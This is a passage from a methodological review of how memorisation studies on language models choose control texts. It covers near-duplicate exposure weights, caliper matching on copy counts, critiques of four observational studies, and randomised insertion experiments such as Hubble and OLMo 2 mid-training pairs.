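Shilov and colleagues measured what near-duplicates, which an exact count misses, are worth by adding artificial 100-token sequences, with altered versions, to the further training of existing models. They then compared how well a membership attack detected the original with how well it did after various numbers of exact copies. The result is a weight $\rho$, the number of exact copies that one altered copy replaces:

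| Alteration | $\rho$ |
|---|---|
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| One random token inserted between runs of 20 | 0.83 |
| Order reversed for 10% of token pairs | about 0.53 |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 0.13–0.34 |

The ranges cover four models in the first two rows and three paraphrasing models in the last. Shared tokens mattered much more than shared meaning.

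If these weights add up, a sequence's effective exposure is

$$E=c+\sum_d \rho_d\,n_d$$

where $c$ is the exact count and $n_d$ the number of near-duplicates at edit distance $d$. The researchers scanned 5% of SlimPajama for near-duplicates of 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each, and scaled up the result. On average there were about 4,000 more copies within 14 edits, with weights of at least 0.6, and roughly 20,000 more within 50 edits, with weights of at least about 0.2. The recorded count is 1,000, but the effective exposure is at least 1,000 + 2,400 + 4,000 = 7,400. This is a rough figure, because the weights come from experiments with ten copies and need not hold for thousands.

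Matching would still work if every sequence had near-duplicates in the same proportion to its exact copies, but the proportion varies widely. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, sampled 2,000 sequences with 32 to 1,024 copies in the Pile. Almost 30% had at least one near-duplicate with no more than four of 100 tokens changed. For 10%, such near-duplicates outnumbered the exact copies. These are minimum figures, because the search covered only text that occurred at least twice. A sequence with 32 exact copies and 32 near-duplicates, each weighted 0.6, has an effective exposure of 51. This is 1.6 times that of a sequence with 32 copies and no near-duplicates, so the pair reaches the caliper's limit even though their recorded counts are equal.

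Uncounted near-duplicates can bias a result, as the pair M2–C3 shows. The recorded counts are 12 and 10. If M2 also has 200 near-duplicates with a weight of 0.6 and C3 has none, the effective exposures are 132 and 10, and the gap in log10 exposure rises from 0.08 to 1.12. If activity rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in exposure, the error from this covariate grows from 0.04 to 0.56. A balance table based on exact counts would not reveal this larger error.

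Near-duplicates don't always make recitation more likely, though. For text with few exact copies, Prashanth and colleagues found that having many sequences with similar prompts had either no relation or a negative relation to memorisation. This is compatible with the insertion experiments, because each altered copy there changed different tokens, so the original wording remained the most common at every position. Natural templates often vary at the same position, as in Wikipedia's articles on French communes, where the name changes and the rest stays. The model learns the template from those copies, but they give conflicting evidence about the name. It is therefore worth recording separately the near-duplicates that keep the continuation and those that change it.

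Removing exact repeats from the corpus makes the count even less informative. Shilov and colleagues estimate that removing copies that share any 50-token run would still leave an average of 2,500 near-duplicates per sequence at an edit distance of 20. Recorded counts would then be close to 1 for every sequence, while real exposure, counting near-duplicates, would range from one to thousands.

### Rare text that passes the test

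Counting errors also affect sequences with low counts, which may appear to have been memorised after a single exposure. Kiyomaru and colleagues looked for such cases with a looser test, which accepted outputs very similar to the true continuation. Most texts that passed and had no exact duplicate had many near-duplicates, such as code with different variable names or property advertisements with different cities.

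They then kept only texts with no near-duplicate either. Their rule counts two 50-token sequences as near-duplicates if they share a run of ten tokens and at least 38 tokens in total, in any order. One author read 20 of the remaining texts for each of two models, all with 950-token prompts:

| Apparent reason for passing | Pythia 12B | LLM-jp 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation copied from the prompt | 55% | 60% |
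| Regular pattern | 45% | 40% |
| Near-duplicates that the search had missed | 0% | 20% |
| Memorisation from one exposure | 0% | 0% |

The second column adds up to more than 100% because some texts had two reasons. Forty texts are too few to rule out memorisation from a single exposure, and shorter prompts contain less text to copy. Still, a memorised group with many low-count sequences needs a check for repetition within the prompt.

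Retraining gives stronger evidence that exact counts are misleading. *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* (Liu, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers deleted every sequence that a model could complete from the training data, then trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences, although their recorded count was now zero. When the researchers also deleted text that shared even short runs of tokens with those sequences, the figure fell to about 1%. They attribute the remaining completions to near-duplicates and ordinary generalisation.

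### Searching the corpus first

A suffix array makes a targeted search of the full corpus practical. It lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so identical sequences are next to each other. Carlini and colleagues used one to list, in a single pass, all sequences that occur between $N$ and $M$ times. For M4, the researcher would list sequences with 25,000 to 63,000 copies, keep web text, run the prefix test, and discard any sequence for which the model outputs another training text. The count must come from the version of the corpus that the model trained on.

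If this produces suitable controls, the problem is solved. If not, there are seven other courses.

### Dropping, sharing or adjusting

The safest option is to drop the sequence, as the caliper excluded M4, and narrow the claim to the remaining sequences. This requires no assumption about M4, but in a real study the dropped sequences may be the ones that prompted the research.

Several memorised sequences can instead share a scarce control. The study should then report the effective number of controls,

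$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the number of times control $i$ appears. If 600 memorised sequences share 200 controls equally, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 200. If one control serves 202 of them and the other 199 serve two each, it is 9. Sharing assumes that the few controls represent all non-memorised text at that count, and the formula is too generous if several come from the same notice. It does nothing for M4 while C7 is the only candidate, because sharing C7 leaves the 33-fold gap unchanged. If the search finds a single control with 30,000 copies, M4 can have a match, but one text gives no idea of how much such controls vary.

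A third option is to accept a stated ratio of counts and adjust for the difference by regression. With the slopes assumed earlier, the adjustment adds 0.86 to C7's activity, 0.76 for copies and 0.10 for vocabulary. As before, this assumes that activity keeps rising linearly beyond 1,200 copies. If it stops rising there, the entire 0.76 added for copies is error.

The acceptable ratio depends on how well the researcher knows the slope. If the slope could be wrong by $u$ per tenfold increase and the largest tolerable error is $t$, the ratio can be at most $10^{t/u}$. With $u=0.2$ and $t=0.05$, this limit is 1.8. For M4 and C7, the same uncertainty in the slope gives an error of 0.30.

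### Changing the comparison

The study can replace the yes/no outcome with the number of tokens reproduced. A sequence with 31 of 32 tokens correct is then no longer treated as the opposite of M4, and the study needs variation in scores instead of complete failures. M4 would be compared with other text that has about 40,000 copies and scores, say, 10 or 20. This comparison is impossible if everything at that count scores 32. Scoring C7 this way doesn't help by itself, because C7 still has 1,200 copies.

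This approach assumes that a higher score means more complete storage, but whether that holds depends on the scoring rule. If the score counts tokens up to the first error, the licence with one extra comment mark would be scored as an early failure, although nearly all the text is right. Counting matching runs anywhere in the output, as Zhang and colleagues do, avoids this but also counts common phrases. The study also no longer answers the original question about recited and non-recited text.

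Alternatively, the researcher can study how activity changes with count by plotting activity against log count separately for memorised and non-memorised text. The researcher compares the curves where both exist and shows only the memorised curve at higher counts. M4 then contributes a point at 40,000 copies without a matched control, but the researcher makes no claim about the effect of memorisation at that count.

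The curve is also hard to interpret as an effect of repetition, because the kind of text changes with the number of copies. Carlini and colleagues found that T5 memorised more of the sequences with 138 to 158 copies than of those with 159 to 196, apparently because most sequences in the first group were mainly blank space. Selection also changes, because the memorised sequences are a small and unusual minority at three copies but may be nearly all the sequences at 40,000.

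### Bounds, and inserted text

A study can give a range for M4 instead of a single estimate. Suppose M4's activity is 5.0 and C7's is 2.5, or 2.6 after adjusting for vocabulary. Assume that activity in non-memorised text does not decrease as the number of copies rises from 1,200 to 40,000, and increases by at most 0.5 for each tenfold rise. A control with 40,000 copies would then have an activity between 2.6 and 3.36, so the difference for M4 lies between 1.64 and 2.40. If the differences for the other three pairs average 1.0, the average for all four lies between 1.16 and 1.35.

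The range depends on the assumed limits, but readers who doubt them can check how wrong they would have to be. For the difference in M4 to disappear, activity would have to rise by about 1.6 per tenfold increase, three times the assumed maximum. This approach gives a less precise answer, and if the difference were smaller, the range might include zero. The limits also don't account for the peculiarities of C7, which is a single text.

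Finally, a researcher who can train a model can insert new text at chosen counts. Inserting a 64-token sequence 40,000 times adds only 2.6 million tokens to a 300-billion-token run, so the main expense is the run. This approach assumes that the model treats inserted text like natural text. Sequences left out at random are fair controls for those inserted 40,000 times, but the model has never seen them, whereas M4 needs a control that the model has seen and not memorised. If the model memorises everything inserted 40,000 times, M4 still has no equal control.

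### A decision rule

The researcher should settle the following order before looking at any activations:

1. **Search the full corpus within the caliper, and correct the counts.** Remove templates and controls whose output is another training text, and compare near-duplicates, $\pi$ and the last training step. This comes first because later steps can't repair a wrong count.
2. **If suitable controls exist, match and allow sharing.** An effective number of about 50 from different documents gives a standard error of 0.14 standard deviations for the control average. With far fewer, treat the sequence as unmatched.
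3. **If the nearest control is outside the caliper, calculate the largest acceptable ratio.** Adjust by regression only if the actual ratio is below it, since beyond that the answer comes mainly from the assumed line.
4. **Otherwise, drop the sequence from the main estimate and give bounds for it separately.** This keeps the matched result free of extrapolation without hiding the heavily repeated text.
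5. **If heavily repeated text is the subject of the study, change the design.** Use a graded score if scores vary at those counts. If they don't, describe the trend, or insert text if the question is about exposure.

For M4, the search looks for a control with 25,000 to 63,000 copies. If it finds none, the study excludes M4 from the main estimate because M4 has 33 times as many copies as C7, far above the limit of 1.8. The main estimate then describes text with 3 to 90 copies. The study reports M4 separately, with a difference between 1.64 and 2.40 under the stated limits.

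## Observational studies: the controls that memorisation researchers chose

Researchers who study real models have seldom applied such strict rules. They often choose controls to sharpen the contrast with memorised text or to make an experiment possible, without balancing the number of copies or the vocabulary. Four studies published since 2024 use controls that range from text that shares little more than length with the memorised text to text that was about as easy for the model to learn.

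### Controls chosen for contrast

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a small model, GPT-Neo 125M, that are involved in reciting training text. They took 13,450 paragraphs of 100 tokens from the Pile, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and counted how many of the next 50 it reproduced before its first error. They used the 442 paragraphs with all 50 tokens correct as the memorised group and the 12,422 with at most ten as the controls. They left the 586 paragraphs in between out of the main comparison.

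All the paragraphs have the same length. Before splitting them into two groups, the researchers removed any that contained words such as "license", "copyright" or "href", or in which fewer than half the tokens were distinct. This took much of the licence text and blank space out of both groups. They don't describe matching the groups on occurrence count, domain or token frequency, although the most common paragraph occurred 40,382 times.

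The difference in copies could be large. If the counts are spread evenly from 1 to 1,000 on a logarithmic scale, and the chance of memorisation is proportional to the logarithm of the count, the memorised paragraphs would have about 3.3 times as many copies as the controls, a standardised difference of 0.6. Leaving out the intermediate paragraphs would widen this gap if they also have intermediate counts. Some controls may also be nearly complete recitations with an error near the start.

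The main finding was that gradients, which measure how strongly the loss responds to a small change in each weight, were smaller overall for memorised text but more concentrated in the lower layers. The comparison used batches of 50 paragraphs from each group. Paragraphs that the model reproduced in part showed an intermediate pattern. Repetition could also produce this gradual shift, because paragraphs that the model reproduces more fully probably have more copies, so the graded response is weaker evidence here than it would usually be.

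Stoehr and colleagues also replaced single tokens in the prompt with random ones and found that the model's continuations changed more easily for controls than for memorised paragraphs. The high probability that the model gives memorised tokens may be enough to explain this, since it takes a larger disturbance for another token to overtake them.

### The head that attends to rare tokens

Attention head 2 of layer 1 stood out in the gradients. It attended strongly to distinctive words such as "Subscribe" and "Washington". To measure this, Stoehr and colleagues ranked the 50 prompt tokens of every paragraph from rarest to most common and added up the attention each rank received across all paragraphs. The head's attention had a correlation of −0.97 with token frequency.

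This figure covers every paragraph, and more than 90% of them are controls, so it describes what the head does in any text rather than a difference between memorised and non-memorised text. It is also weak evidence about individual paragraphs, because adding up thousands of them removes almost all the random variation. Even if the correlation within paragraphs were only −0.1, averages over 13,450 paragraphs could show one stronger than −0.99. Ties may strengthen the correlation further, because tokens with equal frequency share a rank. Many paragraphs therefore have no tokens at the highest ranks, which lowers the total attention there for every head.

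Matching the controls on rarity would show whether the head contributes anything specific to memorised text. The controls would have a similar duplication count and about as many rare tokens, at similar positions in the prompt. "Rare" should mean below a fixed frequency in the corpus, because the rarest token in a plain paragraph may be an ordinary word such as "email".

The researcher would then compare how much attention the head pays to those tokens in each group, and how much of the model's original continuation changes when the head is switched off. If the two groups respond alike, the head processes rare tokens in all text, and its large gradients in memorised text probably came from vocabulary or repetition. If the memorised continuations change drastically while those of the controls stay mostly the same, the case for a memorisation head becomes much stronger. Scoring controls against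 the model's own continuation is important because both groups then start with 50 correct tokens out of 50. Stoehr and colleagues scored controls this way in an experiment on erasing memorised paragraphs.

The two groups may also differ in how much of the continuation the model can guess from the prompt. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) trained image-recognition networks on the attention weights of three larger Pythia models. Memorised sequences that a model could largely guess showed strong activity in the lower layers. When a model had to recall a sequence, it relied more on links between neighbouring tokens in the upper layers. Dentan and colleagues accept the finding about the head but doubt that it holds for all memorised text.

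One of the five memorised paragraphs that Stoehr and colleagues print supports this objection. Its prompt is a newsletter advertisement that starts to repeat just before the prompt ends, so the model can copy the first words of the continuation from the prompt. The objection isn't conclusive, since Dentan and colleagues studied different models and analysed attention weights instead of gradients. A researcher could test it by excluding guessable sequences, or by matching on the share of continuation tokens that already occur in the prompt.

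### Similar wording and the same next token

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for circuits in the same small model. Circuits are small sets of connections between components that reproduce some behaviour of the whole model. To find them, researchers run the model on one text while replacing some of its internal activations with those from another text. The choice of the second text therefore determines how they can interpret a circuit.

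Lasy and colleagues started with 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model reproduced in full, and shortened each prompt until the model's continuation no longer matched the training text. They built two sets of pairs from the shortened prompts.

For the "memorisation decision", the researchers paired each memorised passage with a non-memorised one after which the model predicted the token that would have started the recitation. Among these candidates, they chose the passage whose embedding, the model's own numerical representation of the text, was closest to that of the memorised passage. For the "branch comparison", they used the same shortened prompt twice, followed once by the next token of the training text and once by the token the model ranked highest.

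The two texts in the branch comparison differ only in their last token, so they are matched on almost everything. But the text with the model's preferred token does not occur in the training data, so each pair compares memorised text with unseen text rather than with training text that the model did not memorise.

The decision pairs have the same source, similar subjects and the same target token, but the researchers did not match them on duplication count. In one pair, the prompt is about a South Korean fencer and its partner is about a South Korean sprinter. Texts this similar may be near-duplicates, which risks overmatching. The embeddings also come from the trained model, so matching on them could remove part of the difference under study, much as matching on loss does.

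More seriously, the partner isn't memorised either. After the fencer, the model predicts "who", whereas the recitation would continue with a full stop. After the sprinter, it predicts a full stop by ordinary means. A circuit that carries the full stop from one text to the other may therefore just help to end sentences in short biographies. The researchers could check this with pairs of non-memorised biographies that differ in the same way. If the circuit switches the prediction in those pairs too, it isn't specific to memorisation.

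A circuit of 141 connections, 0.43% of the model, recovered 95% of the difference in the model's output on the decision pairs. For the branch pairs, 14 connections were enough. When Lasy and colleagues applied the 141-connection circuit to the branch pairs, the model's accuracy on the memorised token fell from 97% to about 12%. The 14-connection circuit recovered only 41% of the difference on the decision pairs. They conclude that circuits which start a recitation can also maintain it, but those which only maintain one cannot start it.

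The way the pairs were built could produce the same asymmetry. Branch pairs differ only in the final token, so a circuit needs to carry very little information. Decision pairs differ in names, occupations and dates throughout the prompt, and a circuit that can handle them may also handle the easier branch pairs.

The circuits also performed poorly when the researchers replaced activations with zeros or averages rather than with those from the partner text. This result shows that the circuits depend heavily on the chosen pairs, and Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits could be artefacts of how they built the pairs. It does not refute the circuits, because replacing activations with zeros or averages can disturb a model in unnatural ways.

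### Counts on either side of five

Eichin and colleagues did take repetition into account. For each Pythia model, they drew 32 memorised sequences with more than five copies, 32 memorised sequences with five or fewer, and two control groups of 32 each. They filtered out sequences with many capitals, more than five digits, repeated strings or certain characters typical of code.

The copy-count rule for one control group is unclear. According to the main text, the researchers stratified both memorised sequences and controls by duplication, but the appendix gives both control groups the same limit of five copies or fewer. This is probably an error, because one of the groups is labelled as duplicated. The code, which the researchers promise to release, should show which limit they used.

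The answer affects how to interpret their result that updates from other training data work against frequently repeated memorised sequences but not against the controls. The result is evidence against repetition as the cause only if the sequences in one control group have more than five copies. If the sequences in both control groups have at most five copies, the study has no control for repetition in its most repeated group.

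Even if the appendix is wrong, the counts above five may differ considerably between memorised sequences and controls. If the number of sequences with at least $c$ copies is proportional to $1/c$, and the chance of memorisation is 5% at six copies and rises by 20 percentage points for each tenfold increase, the geometric mean would be about 31 copies for the memorised sequences and 15 for the controls. In samples of 32, the ratio of these means would usually fall between 1.2 and 3.7. If activity rises by 0.5 for each tenfold increase in copies, as assumed earlier, the average error would be 0.16.

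This imbalance is less likely to explain the study's finding on self-alignment, which measures how closely an update computed from a sequence points in the direction that lowers the loss on that sequence. In the feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately, self-alignment was about half as high in both control groups as in the memorised groups. The gap also appears among sequences with at most five copies, where average counts can differ by at most a factor of five. Copy counts could explain the whole gap there only if a difference that small doubled self-alignment, which seems unlikely. Differences in the text itself remain a possible explanation.

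Dentan and colleagues question whether a cutoff at five copies separates two kinds of memorisation. They tested a scheme from Prashanth and colleagues that uses this cutoff, and their networks often confused its categories. On a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect classification), the worst-recognised category scored about 53. In a simpler scheme with only guessed, recalled and non-memorised sequences, the worst-recognised category scored about 84.

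This is a reason to be cautious about treating rare memorised text as a separate phenomenon. It does not undermine the use of count bands for matching, because the bands only have to make the counts more alike. It also does not contradict Eichin and colleagues' results on forgetting, because attention weights in a finished model need not show how training maintained a memory.

### A difference that came before exposure

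Eichin and colleagues also used measurements from single checkpoints to predict which of the 128 sequences the finished model would memorise. For Pythia-1B at step 10,000, predictions were 84.4% accurate using loss alone, 75.0% using the alignment measures alone, and 90.6% using both. Accuracy using both reached 96.1% by step 40,000. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, adding the alignment measures to loss raised accuracy at step 10,000 from 77.3% to 88.3%.

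With so few sequences, the improvement from 84.4% to 90.6% amounts to eight more correct classifications, and the improvement in the larger model amounts to 14. Accuracy at the start of training is more informative. Up to step 256, every combination of measurements already classified 67% to 69% of the sequences correctly. By then the model had completed about 0.2% of its training, so it had probably not yet seen most of the rare memorised sequences.

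These early measurements therefore work almost like a text-only classifier and indicate that the groups differ in wording or difficulty. If the classifier's scores are normally distributed with equal variance, 68% accuracy corresponds to a standardised difference of about 0.9. Near-duplicates could explain part of this difference, but only if some appeared very early in training. The later accuracies are better judged against a baseline of 68% than 50%. Matching on loss at an early checkpoint would reduce the difference between the groups.

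The model may also have been trained on the two groups at different times. All the controls come from the end of the shuffled training data, while the memorised sequences come from a published list for the whole corpus. If training followed the shuffled order, by step 40,000 the model had been trained on about 80% of the memorised sequences with five copies, but on none of the controls that occur only once. Part of the 96.1% accuracy could therefore come from recognising text that the model had already been trained on.

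Timing also affects which texts become controls. *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training*, a short paper on OLMo 2 13B, reports a strong recency bias in memorisation, so a sequence from the end of training that still fails the prefix test may be unusually hard to memorise. Drawing controls from the whole corpus and matching them to memorised sequences on the training step at which each last appeared would remove this difference in timing.

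### Controls that were equally easy to learn

Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, measured difficulty before fine-tuning (further training) the models on the data. They fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Llama-3.2 1B, each on six datasets. Most runs used a million sequences of 128 tokens. They counted a sequence as memorised if the fine-tuned model, given the first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 correctly. They excluded sequences that the original model could already complete.

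For each sequence, they recorded the original model's loss on the continuation, and how much that loss fell after one training step on the sequence alone. They discarded each step after measuring its effect. The two numbers define four categories:

1. The starting loss is below 0.1.
2. The starting loss is higher, and the fall is in the top quarter among sequences with a similar starting loss.
3. The starting loss is higher, and the fall is in the middle half.
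4. The starting loss is higher, and the fall is in the bottom quarter.

The researchers matched each memorised sequence with non-memorised sequences in the same category whose starting loss and one-step fall were both within about 10% of the memorised sequence's values. In category 1, only the starting loss had to match. If fewer than five sequences qualified, the researchers used the five closest in the category.

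Matching on loss is valid here because the researchers measured it before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning cannot have changed it. Matching on the fall in loss after one step is also valid, because the researchers restored the original weights each time.

Starting loss also reflects earlier exposure. For code sequences and the Pythia model, the researchers added up how often the eight-token runs in each continuation occur in the Pile. The median total was 97,500 in category 1 and 637, 223 and 114 in the other three. Controls from the same category as a memorised sequence are therefore likely to be closer to it in exposure during the original training than controls chosen at random.

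A 10% tolerance is much looser for difficult text. At a starting loss of 0.2, controls can have losses from 0.18 to 0.22, a negligible difference. At a starting loss of 3, they can range from 2.7 to 3.3, or from about 15 to 27 in perplexity. The matching also does not control for token frequency or for the website or document that each sequence comes from.

### Repetition in the fine-tuning data

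Borkar and colleagues then counted how often the eight-token runs in each continuation occur elsewhere in the fine-tuning data, again adding up the counts. For Pythia, the median total in category 2 of OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, was 4,700 for memorised sequences and 35 for controls. A 50-token continuation contains 43 such runs, so this is about 109 occurrences per run for memorised sequences and fewer than one for controls.

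Small differences in starting loss are unlikely to explain a gap this wide. The 426 memorised sequences in the comparison may represent far fewer independent texts. Two of the three randomly chosen examples that the researchers print from this category contain the same boilerplate from one website, GMAT Club. Counting each website once, or reporting how many different sites the 426 sequences come from, would show how general the result is.

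The Enron emails initially gave the opposite result. For Pythia, the controls had more overlap than the memorised sequences in three of the four categories:

| Category | Memorised sequences | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,400 | 17,400 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 5,100 |
| 3 | 7,200 | 14,200 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 17,800 |

Borkar and colleagues attribute this to headers, disclaimers and forwarded text that many emails share. A sum of the counts of short runs is very sensitive to such phrases. If one eight-token phrase from a header occurs 17,000 times, the total is at least 17,000 even if the other 42 runs occur nowhere else. Repeating that phrase does little to teach the model the remaining tokens.

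When the researchers counted 32-token runs instead, the memorised sequences had more overlap in all four categories. In category 2, for example, the median was 426 for memorised sequences and 109 for non-memorised ones. Longer runs are a better measure here because the prefix test requires 50 consecutive correct tokens. However, the researchers report them only for Enron, where counting shorter runs had produced an unexpected result. Using both lengths for all six datasets would show whether the other results also depend on run length.

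### What the fallback does to closeness

Where good controls are scarce, the rule of taking the five closest sequences replaces caliper matching with ordinary nearest-neighbour matching. A control can then differ from its memorised sequence by any amount, as long as it is in the same category. Borkar and colleagues do not report how far these controls were from their memorised sequences. The fallback ensures that every memorised sequence has a control, but it hides the lack of common support that a strict caliper would reveal.

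The only groups in which most memorised sequences needed the fallback were some from FineWeb (web pages) and PG-19 (books), and category 1 of Enron for Qwen and Llama. Another reversal occurred in category 1 of Enron for Qwen, where the median overlap was 15,900 for memorised sequences and 22,100 for controls. Poor matches may have contributed to this difference.

The groups from FineWeb and PG-19 are also very small, with between 2 and 27 memorised sequences each for Pythia. The most extreme ratio, 708 to 1 in category 4 of PG-19, comes from only two sequences, a clause of the US Constitution and a link to a Project Gutenberg file. Reporting the share of sequences that used the fallback, and repeating the comparison without those sequences, would separate these weak results from the stronger ones.

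Another problem with Category 1 is that its controls need not match the memorised sequences on the one-step fall in loss. In most settings, this fall was large for the memorised sequences relative to their starting loss, so the controls may have been harder to learn even when the starting losses were close.

### The most exposed conclusions

| Study | Control rule | Made alike | Left open | Most exposed conclusion |
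|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stoehr and colleagues | At most 10 of 50 tokens correct | Length, absence of some boilerplate | Count, domain, token frequency, copying from the prompt | Gradients of memorised text are concentrated in the lower layers |
| Lasy and colleagues | Closest embedding and same target token, or same prompt with another last token | Source, subject, most of the wording | Count in the decision pairs, exposure in the branch pairs | Circuits that start a recitation can also maintain it, but not the reverse |
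| Eichin and colleagues | Two control groups, meant to lie on either side of five copies | Length, some features of the text, low counts | Counts above five, difficulty, time of exposure | The finished model's memorisation is predictable early in training |
| Borkar and colleagues | Similar starting loss and one-step fall, or the five closest | Dataset, length, difficulty before fine-tuning | Token frequency, website, distance of fallback controls | Memorised text has more overlap in the small FineWeb and PG-19 groups |

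The evidence is clearest against the early predictions, because the groups differed greatly when measured at step 256. For the gradients, a large imbalance in copies is likely, but nobody has measured it. The gradient finding may still be correct, since Eichin and colleagues also located much of memorisation in the lower layers, and their count bands limit the imbalance at least among rare sequences. But those sequences differed in difficulty too, so the agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it appears.

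Borkar and colleagues' results for OpenWebMath and code are the least vulnerable, because the groups are larger and few sequences needed the fallback. But these results show only an association between repetition and memorisation, and some other property of boilerplate could contribute to it.

The comparison by Stoehr and colleagues would be the easiest to improve. Their data include a count for every paragraph and 28 controls for each memorised paragraph. A researcher could match on count and token frequency and recompute the gradients without training a new model.

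## Randomised experiments: inserted text and partners chosen by coin flip

Rematching Stoehr and colleagues' paragraphs would make the two groups alike in copies and vocabulary, but the groups could still differ in something nobody has measured. A researcher who can train a model can instead choose at random which texts enter the training data and how often. The number of copies is then unrelated to how predictable or formulaic a text is, except by chance. With 1,000 texts in each group, the standardised difference on any given property, measured or not, will usually be below about 0.09.

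Insertion also helps with the scarcity of controls at high copy counts. Text with hundreds of copies in a web corpus is mostly boilerplate, but an experimenter can insert 256 copies of a passage from an obscure novel and set aside similar passages as controls before training starts.

### The same text in two models

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, continued training Pythia models twice from the same checkpoint, once on the original data (the control) and once on the same data with new sequences inserted at regular intervals (the treatment). The inserted sequences came from 100 texts, each 256 tokens long and published after the Pile was compiled. Each text is its own control, because the researchers could test it on a model trained with it and on one trained without it.

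Their main finding was that word-for-word memorisation requires repetition. After a single exposure, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced at most about 12 tokens on average, and fewer when the training batch was larger. This average covers only 16 sequences, but *Position* (2026), which argues for studying models throughout training, cites newer experiments that support the same conclusion.

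Huang and colleagues also inserted shuffled versions of the texts, with the same tokens in random order. The models usually memorised shorter stretches of these than of the originals. An original and its shuffled version have the same length, number of copies and token frequencies, so a balance table with only those covariates would show a perfect match despite the difference in memorisation.

The 160-million-parameter control model correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens in the memorised sequences without having seen those sequences. The researchers excluded these tokens when they looked for the components involved in recitation.

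### Copies assigned at random

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, with 1 or 8 billion parameters and 100 or 500 billion training tokens. The "standard" model in each pair received ordinary web text, and the "perturbed" model also received book passages, biographies, chats and test questions. For most collections, they randomly assigned each text to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies. They first removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the texts, so the assigned counts would be accurate.

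The texts with 0 copies are ready-made controls. There are about 28 times as many of them as texts with 256 copies.

Memorisation increased with more copies, but the number of copies at which it appeared depended on the measure. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, Wikipedia passages with four copies had a lower loss than unseen ones. Exact recitation of 100 tokens after a 50-token prompt did not differ from that of unseen passages until 16 copies.

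For two collections of paraphrases, the researchers randomly chose one of two sentences with the same meaning and inserted it. The models began to prefer the inserted version once there were about four copies of it.

The same number of copies led to less memorisation in the larger corpus, so counts from corpora of different sizes are not comparable. The 1-billion-parameter model did not retain texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it memorised more when all the copies came in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. This supports matching on when a sequence last appeared, as the observational results of Kiyomaru and colleagues also suggested.

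### Twelve groups of equal difficulty

von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, compared ordinary left-to-right training with a method in which the model receives the text before and after a gap and then predicts the missing part. They inserted 33,720 excerpts from Project Gutenberg, each 4,096 tokens long, in 12 groups of 2,810. The first group appeared once and the last 128 times.

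To balance the groups, the researchers measured each excerpt's perplexity with a model trained only on web text. The group means all lay between 36.8952 and 36.8958. But the researchers do not describe a random draw, and equal mean perplexity does not guarantee equal spread or balance on other properties. With groups this large, a simple random draw would usually have kept the standardised difference between any two groups below about 0.05 on every property.

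The memorisation test used ten 32-token stretches from each excerpt, with the preceding 100 tokens as the prompt. A stretch counted as extractable if the model assigned the whole continuation a probability of at least 0.1%. After left-to-right training, 3,279 stretches (1.0%) were extractable, compared with 2,230 (0.7%) after fill-in-the-middle training. As the number of copies increased, extraction under left-to-right training rose quickly and then levelled off. Under fill-in-the-middle training, it rose roughly in proportion to the number of copies, and at 128 copies it was slightly higher than under left-to-right training.

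Both models reproduced text near the start of an excerpt much better than text from random positions. Two stretches of the same excerpt have the same count but different chances of memorisation, so position in the document is another covariate to match on.

### One partner in, one partner out

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) combined matching with random assignment. The Allen Institute for AI had trained OLMo 2 1B on 4 trillion tokens and then on 50 billion more in a stage called mid-training. Banaei and colleagues repeated the mid-training with the same data in the same order, but replaced 0.2% of the 4,096-token chunks with their own documents. The model from the institute's original run served as the control.

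They chose the documents as follows:

1. Collect candidates, mainly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts. If a document is meant to be new to the model, search all the training data and reject it if it shares a run of 40 or more words.
2. Divide the candidates from each source into quartiles by length.
3. Within each quartile, sort the documents by how well the model predicted them before mid-training, and pair neighbours.
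4. Flip a coin for each pair. Insert one document and hold out the other.

This produced 7,814 pairs, matched on difficulty measured before exposure. Partners can still differ in subject or vocabulary, but each was equally likely to be inserted. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, matched members and non-members on many properties in their OLMo 2 collection but could not randomise membership.

Let $L(d)$ be the average log probability per token of document $d$. Its gain is

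$$\tau(d)=L_{\text{treated}}(d)-L_{\text{control}}(d)$$

For pair $i$, let $\delta_i$ be the gain of the inserted document minus the gain of its partner. The estimated effect of insertion is the average of these differences over all $N$ pairs:

$$\hat\tau=\frac{\delta_1+\delta_2+\dots+\delta_N}{N}$$

The main analysis used 4,832 pairs of new documents, with one document from each pair inserted once. The effect was 0.0221 nats (natural-log units) per token, so a single exposure raised the typical probability of a correct token by about 2.2%. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs.

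The researchers tested whether chance could explain this by randomly reversing the signs of the pair differences 100,000 times, as if the coins had fallen differently. None of these reversals produced an average difference as large as the real one.

The effect varied widely between pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.0309. A classifier based on the gain had an AUC of 0.767 but found only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a 1% false-alarm rate. Thirteen pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting the average effect. A few pairs can therefore be enough to detect an average effect if they are this well matched, although a single pair is weak evidence.

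### Gains without insertion

The held-out documents also became more probable, although neither model had seen them:

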